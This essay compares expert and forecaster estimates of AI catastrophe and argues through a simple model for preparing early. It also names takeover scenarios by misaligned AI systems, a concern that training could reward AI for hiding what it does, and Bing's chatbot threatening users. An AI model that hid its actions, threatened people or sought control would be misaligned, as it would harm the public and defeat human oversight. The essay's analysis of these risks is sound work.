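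The sample also leaves out many of the people closest to the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the fourth round because they now publish less at the venues it draws on. The results therefore reflect the views of researchers who publish, rather than those of the whole industry. They are also old for this field, since the researchers answered more than 18 months before publication and well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

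### Funding and forecasting skill

Some critics distrust the series because the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. They worry that its funders might want alarming results and that Grace's team could produce them through small choices in the design. Grace agrees that asking about funding is reasonable, but says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents, to reduce the bias that critics worry about. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

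Readers have to take her word for the team's motives, but the survey's design is easier to check. AI Impacts has published its questions and kept nearly all of them the same since 2016, so it can't have adjusted the wording each time to get a higher number. The organisation's interests do affect its decision to ask about extinction and the attention the answer gets. The same respondents put misinformation well ahead of misaligned AI, but far fewer headlines mention the misinformation result.

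The remaining criticism of all such surveys is that knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting how those systems will affect society, and there are no past cases of extinction to calculate a rate from. Grace largely accepts this. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and observes that researchers' answers vary so much that most must be quite inaccurate.

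Grace gives two reasons to survey researchers anyway. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried about existential risk. People have often claimed that none are, which would reassure the public if it were true. Second, a minister who decides whether to regulate a technology has to guess how harmful it will be, and Grace thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess.

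The first reason is strong because it doesn't require any of the forecasts to be accurate. The second is weaker. Averaging many guesses cancels out individual errors but not shared ones, and researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences may share many. The expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved by more than a decade between 2022 and 2023. The release of a single chatbot may have been a good reason to reconsider, but estimates that change so much in a year are a poor basis for precise calculations. Grace herself recommends treating the numbers as rough and responding with urgent, more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact figures.

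## What safety specialists and forecasting panels say

Few of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys have studied AI's dangers in depth. Specialists in AI safety and governance work on them full time, and experienced forecasters have track records that others can check. Individual answers and panel medians from these two groups range from less than 0.1% to 95%, partly because people disagree and partly because they answered very different questions.

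### Which scenario would it be?

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 specialists in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have occurred. One was takeover by a single AI system, as described in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*: many influence-seeking systems failing together, and systems pursuing goals that are easy to measure. The other two were a war that AI had helped to cause, and deliberate misuse of AI.

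The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" got 20%, more than any scenario with a name.

These probabilities are conditional on AI causing a catastrophe, so they don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who gives misuse 12.5% and thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe puts the chance of a catastrophe through misuse at 0.125%. If they thought AI had a 50% chance of causing one, that figure would be 6.25%. In a separate question about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at any time, the specialists' median answer was 10% and their mean was 23%.

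A scenario's conditional probability can also fall while the total risk grows. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-system takeover since they entered the field. Suppose one of them began with an 8% chance of such a takeover and 2% for everything else, so that the takeover made up 80% of the total. If she later raised everything else to 8% and left the takeover at 8%, its share would drop to 50%, while the total would rise from 10% to 16%. Clarke and his co-authors similarly suggest that respondents may now expect other scenarios to happen first without finding Bostrom's any less plausible.

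The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed a lot. Most (89%) gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less, yet every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The specialists also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

The specialists answered the survey two years before the release of ChatGPT, when most of the "other" scenarios they described had no public write-up. Writers have since published several more scenarios, including Critch's production web and coups with obedient AI, so specialists might divide the probability quite differently today.

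### Safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on existential dangers, surveyed those due to attend. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

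The question did not mention AI, so the figure also covers nuclear war and other causes, although AI was probably the main one for this audience. The figure also combines extinction and permanent disempowerment, which are very different outcomes. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

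Forty-three of the 59 leaders also wanted the field to do more work on people using AI to seize power. As a group, they leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, and this lean came mostly from those who expect very capable AI to arrive later. These answers are about where extra effort would help most, so someone could rank misaligned AI as the greater danger but think it already gets enough attention.

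### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about a much shorter period. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study that ran from September to November 2025. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously and see the others' answers and reasons before each new round.

The study divides AI's dangers into 24 areas, and experts rated only the areas they knew about. For each area, an expert distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-wide damage that cannot be measured in deaths or dollars, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

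The experts gave 18 of the 24 areas at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no further measures against AI's risks. They then assumed that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

| Risk area | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no further measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
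| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with the measures, no area fell below 5%. The experts had to imagine the measures for themselves, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description brief. The right-hand column therefore can't show what any particular law would achieve.

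Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the areas together, because they didn't ask about the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The areas also overlap. An engineered disease could belong under weapons or under dangerous capabilities, which covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, however they lead to harm. Competition is a cause of disasters rather than a separate kind of disaster. The total depends on how much correlation and overlap there is. If 18 independent catastrophes each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If every expert had been thinking of the same event under different names, the total would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

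### What the forecasting panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can make better predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year series of surveys that compares AI experts with members of the public and with superforecasters, people whose past predictions on many subjects were unusually accurate.

In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives median estimates of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

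The threshold of 50 deaths is low enough that a single train crash caused by faulty AI signalling could meet it. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The 62% figure therefore mostly reflects accidents and attacks that a country would survive, and it offers little support for any takeover scenario.

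The panel also considered a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. A tenth of today's population is about 800 million people. Forecasters answered separately for slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

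| Median expert's probability of the larger disaster | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a disaster of this size from any cause by 2100. Experts who attributed less of this risk to AI thought other dangers remained substantial in their own right.

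These figures don't cover outcomes in which people lose power without dying, so they can't confirm or refute the safety leaders' 25%. In a more closely related forecast, the panel's median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

A reader needs a probability for each world to combine the two columns into one estimate. For example, someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance, ignoring anything in between, would get 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4% by 2100.

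The panel has had trouble with this probability. In the survey's first wave, the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that each scenario best matched events, and at first it reported the answers as if they were probabilities of the scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by a writer who uses the name titotal, criticised this because an answer of 20% might come from someone who sees a 20% chance that everyone will agree progress was rapid, or from someone who is sure that a fifth of the panel will say so whatever happens. The institute revised its report. One reader defended the form of the question because people sometimes answer more honestly about what others will say than about their own views. The criticism doesn't affect the forecasts of deaths and damage, but it makes combining two conditional figures into one less reliable.

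### Why the two results are so far apart

The two studies overlap in the years up to about 2030. The panel's experts gave a harmful event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, assuming it would happen by 2050. Multiplying this by the 62% chance they gave of such an event by 2050 yields about 16%, and the superforecasters' figures yield 17.5%. Multiplying two medians gives only a rough guide to what a panel believes, but it is good enough for this comparison.

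The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% probability to dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high as the panel's. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* sets out their five-level scale, on which 1 to 99 casualties count only as "substantial", the middle level. Any single AI-driven event that killed a million people or did $100 billion of damage would also meet the panel's definition, so the panel's figure should be much higher than the experts'.

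Part of the explanation may be how the studies count financial losses. Both use $100 billion, but the panel's question was about one event, whereas the Delphi experts rated the harm over five years and may have added up many smaller losses. In 2025 the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime. Even with slow AI progress, the panel's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If losses grow steadily between those years, the total for 2026 to 2030 is about $170 billion. AI would not cause all of these losses, but a fraud specialist could reach the Delphi threshold without imagining any single disaster. The Delphi definition also includes lasting harm to democracy and rights, which the panel's leaves out. Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind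 of harm was easiest to picture.

The averages also differ, since the Delphi figures are means and the panel's are medians. If eight experts out of ten say 5% and the other two say 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 22%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts diverged sharply over the probability of catastrophe, and with that kind of disagreement a few high answers can pull up the mean.

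The form of the Delphi question may also have raised the answers. An expert with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might put 20 in each, and a slightly better-informed expert might still leave a few points in the last level. This is conjecture, but it would help explain why no area fell below 5%. In the earlier experiment by Karger and colleagues, a different answer format changed estimates of extinction far more than this.

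The Delphi figures of 10% and above also assume that nobody takes further measures, while the panel forecast what would happen given whatever governments and companies actually do. With pragmatic measures, the highest Delphi figure is 12%, below the panel's 16%. The two figures are still hard to compare, because the 12% covers one area out of 24 and mostly refers to much greater harm.

The superforecasters thought a harmful event by 2050 was more likely than the panel's own experts did, so the rest of the difference can't be explained simply by specialists being alarmed and forecasters being calm. Researchers would have to put both questions to the same people to find out how much each difference matters. Until then, it would be wrong to quote the Delphi result as a 10% chance of a million deaths.

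The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) urges readers to examine the pathways to disaster, and the assumptions and mathematics behind probabilities that look precise. For example, Saeri and colleagues put a range of 16.9% to 26.4% around their Delphi estimate of 21.5%, but that range reflects only the variation among the experts who answered, and would be just as narrow if they had all made the same mistake. The researchers describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

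### Selection and herding

People who think AI poses little danger seldom make a career of AI safety, so the safety leaders' 25% figure depends partly on who enters the field. The figure could still be right, because some people join after examining the arguments and finding them sound. But their agreement adds little to the arguments themselves, and a sceptic who has rejected those arguments has no reason to change their mind because others accepted them.

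Even among specialists, estimates vary with the organisations surveyed. In 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, surveyed 44 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Their median probability that the future would turn out drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what people intended was 30%. That is three times the median in Clarke's survey, which had asked about a wider set of dangers that included misuse. The mean was 80% among MIRI staff and 28% among respondents who named another employer.

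The makeup of the sample explains only part of that difference. Clarke and his co-authors had respondents choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. Respondents to the 2021 survey gave their own number, and some may also have leaned towards the known views of the person asking.

Selection also affects forecasts of when the danger might arrive. The safety leaders' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033. They took AGI to mean AI that could do more than 90% of jobs better and more cheaply than people. The panel's experts said 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel's definition leaves out physical work but requires AI to beat a very good professional in every other occupation. Neither definition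 is clearly easier to meet, so differences of opinion probably account for much of the 17-year gap.

Forecasting contests also have selection problems. The institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took months of work, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject or open to strange conclusions.

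The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to narrow the disagreement through discussion among 22 people. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved far towards the other, which suggests that the groups don't differ only because they have heard different arguments. They may also differ in how quickly they expect the world to change or how much evidence they demand before believing in an unprecedented event.

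Herding, where people copy one another's answers, is a different problem. Before the 2026 summit, many participants could read memos by prominent colleagues, some of which argued for more work on AI-enabled seizures of power. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, given them these memos, and then reported the resulting agreement as the opinion of the field. An organiser replied that many participants had formed their views long before, and that many had probably answered before reading the memos. The criticism applies more strongly to the finding on priorities, which closely matches the memos, than to the 25% figure.

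Shared errors reduce the value of a large sample very quickly. Suppose the errors of any two leaders have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 would mean complete independence. Averaging *n* such answers removes random error only as well as

*n* / (1 + 0.2(*n* − 1))

independent answers would. For 59 leaders that is 59/12.6, or fewer than five. The correlation is invented, and the true one could easily be higher.

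The Delphi method shows experts one another's answers. This lets them correct misunderstandings, and anonymity stops them from deferring to the most famous person in the group. But an expert who sees a chart of everyone else's estimates may also move towards the middle without learning anything. Agreement in the final round could therefore come from corrected misunderstandings or from conformity.

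### A record of underestimating progress

Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest programming tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year remaining, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covered an earlier wave, had already suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

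Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 264 panel members twice rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Most individuals' ratings changed little.

Forecasters' record of underestimating AI's test scores is a reason to give more weight to the column for rapid progress, where the panel's risk estimates are at least five times as high. It is not evidence that the estimates in that column are too low, because those depend on how much harm a given ability would do, which forecasters have sometimes overestimated. They can be too quick to assume that high test scores will carry over into the world. Before the 2025 laboratory trial of novices, for instance, they expected AI to help far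 more than it did.

Forecasters may also misjudge how fast governments respond. The panel's median forecast for when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds was 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The models had already been released, so the order didn't meet the survey's definition, but it was close enough to suggest that 2030 may be too late. An earlier response would lower the risk, unlike faster AI progress, which raises it.

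### Warnings from individuals

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then wrote that he personally saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The panel's median expert gave a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. Hubinger's estimate is at least twice as high, even though it is for a far worse outcome and covers less than half the time.

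Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that week. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but he gave no number. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* (2026) sets out his reasons, which include AI taking over AI research and the possibility that training rewards systems for hiding what they do. Two months later, he told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that, without a slowdown, he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is a forecast of what AI could do. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe would also have to include the chance that AI tried and succeeded.

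Company staff may know more than outsiders about the newest models, but newspapers report on the researchers who resign or raise the alarm, and rarely on those who keep working without much worry. A handful of public statements can't show what most staff think.

Mathematicians have joined the argument since AI began to solve famous problems in their field, and they don't agree either. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains that he agreed to advise a new safety institute because he doesn't know how much he ought to worry. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He argues that existing systems improve within frameworks that people designed, and that none has come close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. If he is right,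 scenarios that begin with runaway self-improvement are much less likely in the near future. His argument applies less to the use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons, because existing systems may already help with those.

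## The argument for planning early

Experts disagree so much about the probability of an AI catastrophe that governments and AI companies will probably have to decide how to prepare before anyone settles it. People who argue for planning early think they should start now, without waiting for proof that the danger is real. The argument has four premises:

1. The harm is likely enough to be worth preventing, and it would be hard to reverse.
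2. Protection takes a long time to put in place.
3. People can't count on a warning that arrives while there is still time to prepare.
4. They can already do some of the useful work.

A government has a reason to wait if it believes the harm would be reversible, because it could repair the damage afterwards. The same is true if it believes that protection takes only a week to set up or that a timely warning is certain, because it could prepare when the warning comes. And if nobody yet knows what would help, early spending achieves nothing.

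### Acting now compared with waiting

Suppose a government can prepare now or prepare only if it gets a warning. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss that preparation prevents, and *c* the cost of preparing. If the danger is real, a warning arrives in time with probability *q*. For simplicity, assume that there are no false alarms and that late preparation works as well as early preparation.

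A government that acts now pays *c* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, because preparation doesn't prevent everything. A government that waits pays *c* only if a warning comes, but it loses all of *L* if the danger arrives without one. Its expected cost is

*pq*[*c* + (1 − *r*)*L*] + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*.

Acting now is therefore cheaper when

*p*(1 − *q*)*rL* > *c*(1 − *pq*).

The left side is the loss that early preparation prevents when no warning would have come. The right side is the money a government can expect to save by waiting.

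For example, suppose a danger has a 5% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Preparation costs 4 units and prevents 20% of the loss. If the chance of a timely warning is 50%, the left side is 5 and the right side is 3.9, so the government should act now. If the chance is 90%, the left side is 1 and the right side is 3.8, so it should wait. The two sides are equal when the chance is about 61%. Two people who agree about the danger and the cost of preparing can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how likely a timely warning is.

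The assumption that late preparation works as well as early preparation matters just as much. Each figure below is the cost of preparing plus the remaining expected loss.

| | Act now | Wait, 50% chance of warning | Wait, 90% chance of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and late preparation work equally well | 44.0 | 45.1 | 41.2 |
| Late preparation works half as well | 44.0 | 47.6 | 45.7 |
| Early preparation works half as well | 49.0 | 45.1 | 41.2 |

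If late preparation is rushed and prevents only half as much harm as early preparation, acting now is better even when a warning is 90% likely. But waiting is better, even when a warning is only 50% likely, if early preparation works half as well as late preparation, perhaps because people misunderstand the danger.

Whether to prepare early still depends on the probability of the danger. At 1%, preparation costs 4 units and prevents an expected loss of only 2, so it isn't worthwhile even if there is no chance of a warning. At 10%, preparing now is better than waiting unless the chance of a timely warning is above about 82%.

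When the possible loss is as large as human extinction, the cost of preparing hardly matters to the decision. If *L* were a million units, even someone who put the danger at 1% should act now unless a timely warning was more than 99.8% likely. Critics are right to be suspicious of this reasoning, because a large enough loss would justify almost any expense on almost any evidence. The same arithmetic is also a reason to prepare carefully, because at these stakes the possibility that a plan could backfire matters more than its cost. A measure that accidentally raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points would do 10 units of expected harm, more than twice what it cost.

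### Likely enough, and hard to reverse

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject putting a number on *p*. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them, and they conclude that policymakers should not act on such speculation.

With so little data, there is good reason to distrust any exact figure, including a sceptic's 0.1%. But a government that decides to wait is also relying on a guess, since waiting makes sense only if the danger is small or a warning is likely. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares the problem with defence planning. Military planners disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one anyway. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious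 consequences and would demand a lot of preparation.

This comparison only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. Wars and terrorist attacks have happened many times, so planners have some idea of what they look like and which preparations help. Nobody has that experience with an AI takeover. Planners also can't prepare for every plausible disaster, so they need at least a rough idea of which ones are more likely to decide where to spend their money.

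A lack of past disasters is also weak evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. If each launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still be a 39% chance of nine successes in a row.

But NASA could redesign the shuttle and fly again, so Challenger is also an example of people learning from a failure. The case for preparing in advance is strongest for harms that allow no second attempt, such as a takeover or a permanent loss of human influence. It is weaker for most cyberattacks and accidents, where governments can learn from the early cases, although those cases still harm people.

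### Why protection may be slow

Some protective work has to happen in sequence. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. Hiring more people doesn't speed up such work much, so it may need to start earlier. Ord is less certain of this reason for early work than of his others, because examples from business suggest that a couple of years is usually enough.

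MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years. The leaders in office when very powerful AI arrives will have been chosen earlier, and they will need background knowledge that they may not have time to acquire in a crisis.

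MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If the last century had happened ten times faster, they note, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and the first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. At that speed, technology would change as much during a five-year treaty negotiation as it now does in fifty years.

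One objection is that AI would speed up protection too. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, preparations for other problems won't matter, and if it does what people want, it can solve those problems for us. On this view, people should work on alignment now and leave nearly everything else for later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait for more advanced AI. They see little value in preparing for nanotechnology today, and they expect AI to make most manual searching for new drugs obsolete. But some dangers could arrive before the AI that would help with them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence built there.

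Other problems have solutions that are available only for a limited time. AI researchers can influence companies today by refusing to work for them, but they will lose most of that influence once AI does their research. The United States and China might both agree now that whichever country reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits, but a country that has already won has no reason to accept that deal. Before then, a country with a 20% chance of winning everything might prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first fifth of an enormous fortune is worth more to it than the last.

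This is a good reason to negotiate early, although MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very hard, and hope AI could help. Their argument about lead times depends heavily on the expected acceleration, which many AI researchers doubt. If technology keeps advancing at its present pace, institutions will have much more time to adapt.

Very fast progress could also undermine the case for some preparations. In RAND's forecasting study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note that some credible forecasters expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, and that much of the institutional preparation the study recommends might come too late. They call this an argument for urgency. That is right for measures that people can speed up, but not for a safeguard that would take six years to build if the danger arrives in three.

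### The evidence dilemma

AI often changes faster than researchers can study its effects. If governments act on thin evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive before they are ready. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) calls this the evidence dilemma.

Many policymakers and researchers want to wait for more evidence, at least before adopting strict rules. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, saying the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published the same year, seventeen researchers argued that governments should require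 a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies to deal with it.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users. Some harms are much easier to measure than others. Much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court.

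Some advocates of early planning compare today's demands for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for decades. The comparison is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence and what they stand to gain, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was denying it, whereas much of the evidence for the most extreme AI scenarios is missing.

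Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce a reporting requirement sooner, because the reports will provide the missing evidence.

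Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models with a government, having independent experts assess the risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents. By February 2025, the European Union had adopted most of these at least in part, while the United Kingdom had only its AI Security Institute. None of the seven governments they compared had given courts the power to judge a developer's safety documents against those of its competitors.

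Such rules would raise *q*, the chance of a timely warning in the earlier calculation. If they raised it from 50% to 90%, the government's best choice would change from acting now, at a cost of 44, to waiting, at a cost of 41.2. The rules would be worth having if they cost less than 2.8 units. The two sides might also agree on them, since the seventeen researchers objected to highly committal policies without strong evidence, and few people would consider an incident report highly committal.

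The events of 2026 partly support both sides. AI agents attacked real organisations without causing a catastrophe, and several developers published detailed accounts. This is the kind of early warning that people who favour waiting hope for. But Anthropic found its own three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and OpenAI had failed to act on earlier signals. Reporting rules would help with the first problem but less with the second, because they don't ensure that anyone responds to a warning in time.

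### What people can usefully do now

Ord's main reason for delay is "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that it was the wrong approach, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that AI wasn't the greatest danger. For this reason, Ord thought in 2014 that specific research might have less than a tenth the value of the same research done later.

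A loss of that size would reverse the conclusion of the earlier example. If early preparation prevented 2% of the loss instead of 20%, it would cost 4 units and prevent an expected loss of only 1 unit.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, describes a version of this problem that affects experiments. Researchers have to test their safety methods on the AI systems they have. If the first superintelligent system has a different design, some of those results may not apply to it. As superintelligence gets closer, researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system.

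Ord recommends starting with work that would still be useful if the danger turned out differently, such as finding out which problems matter most, training people, raising money and gaining political influence. He also favours persuading others to join, and suggests that an hour spent on this early could plausibly produce a hundred hours of work later. He warns that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He gives no data for the hundredfold return or for the tenfold loss from premature research, so both figures are best read as illustrations of how much timing could matter.

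Some early research also stayed useful longer than the argument from nearsightedness implies. Omohundro's work on instrumental goals did not depend on guessing the right design, and researchers still use the idea to interpret what AI agents do. Ord himself makes an exception for early research that helps people learn whether a risk is credible, or that gives the subject enough academic standing to attract more researchers.

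Ord's advice also depended on when he gave it. The survey he used gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. Today's safety leaders expect artificial general intelligence around 2033. If they are right, Ord's reasoning now supports doing much more direct work on specific dangers. Someone who accepts the forecasting panel's date of 2050 has more reason to keep building skills and institutions.

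### Rules that protect large companies, and the price of delay

Early rules could make it harder for new companies to compete. Suppose every AI developer had to spend $5 million a year on safety assessments. This would be 0.025% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. The large company might even welcome the rule. If fewer competitors survived, power over AI would become more concentrated, which is one of the dangers early planning is supposed to reduce.

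Casper and colleagues answer a slightly different objection, that their proposals would burden developers. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures. This eases the concern for those three companies but may increase it for future rivals, which would have to build the same systems from scratch.

One remedy is to apply the rules only to models that exceed a set training cost or amount of computing power. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, where the main risk is that some companies will do unnecessary paperwork. A company that can afford a very expensive training run can probably also afford to register it. But as technology improves, a fixed threshold may cover small developers or miss dangerous models that cost less to build.

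Slowing AI down would have a different drawback, because people would wait longer for its benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could greatly extend healthy lives, so even a year's delay might mean some people die of diseases it would have cured.

Delay could also prolong other existential dangers, since a superintelligent AI that did what people wanted might protect them from those dangers. McAleese guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. On his figures, waiting a year reduces the total risk only if other dangers add less than one percentage point during that year. Natural dangers such as asteroids add only about 0.0001 points, but engineered diseases and other new technologies could add much more.

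McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain. The benefit of waiting might shrink over time if researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so an argument for a one-year delay doesn't necessarily justify a ten-year delay. The objection also applies only to preparations that slow AI down, and writing a shutdown procedure or protecting whistleblowers would hardly do that.

### Szilard's secrecy campaign

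In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently fled the Nazis, realised that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. He patented the idea in 1934 and offered it to the British War Office so that it would stay secret. The War Office had accepted it by 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) uses the participants' papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

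In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they disliked secrecy and thought his proposed chain reaction wouldn't work. They were right that the mechanisms he had in mind at the time would not have worked.

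The danger became much clearer in January 1939, when Szilard learned that scientists had split the uranium atom. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help keep fission research secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

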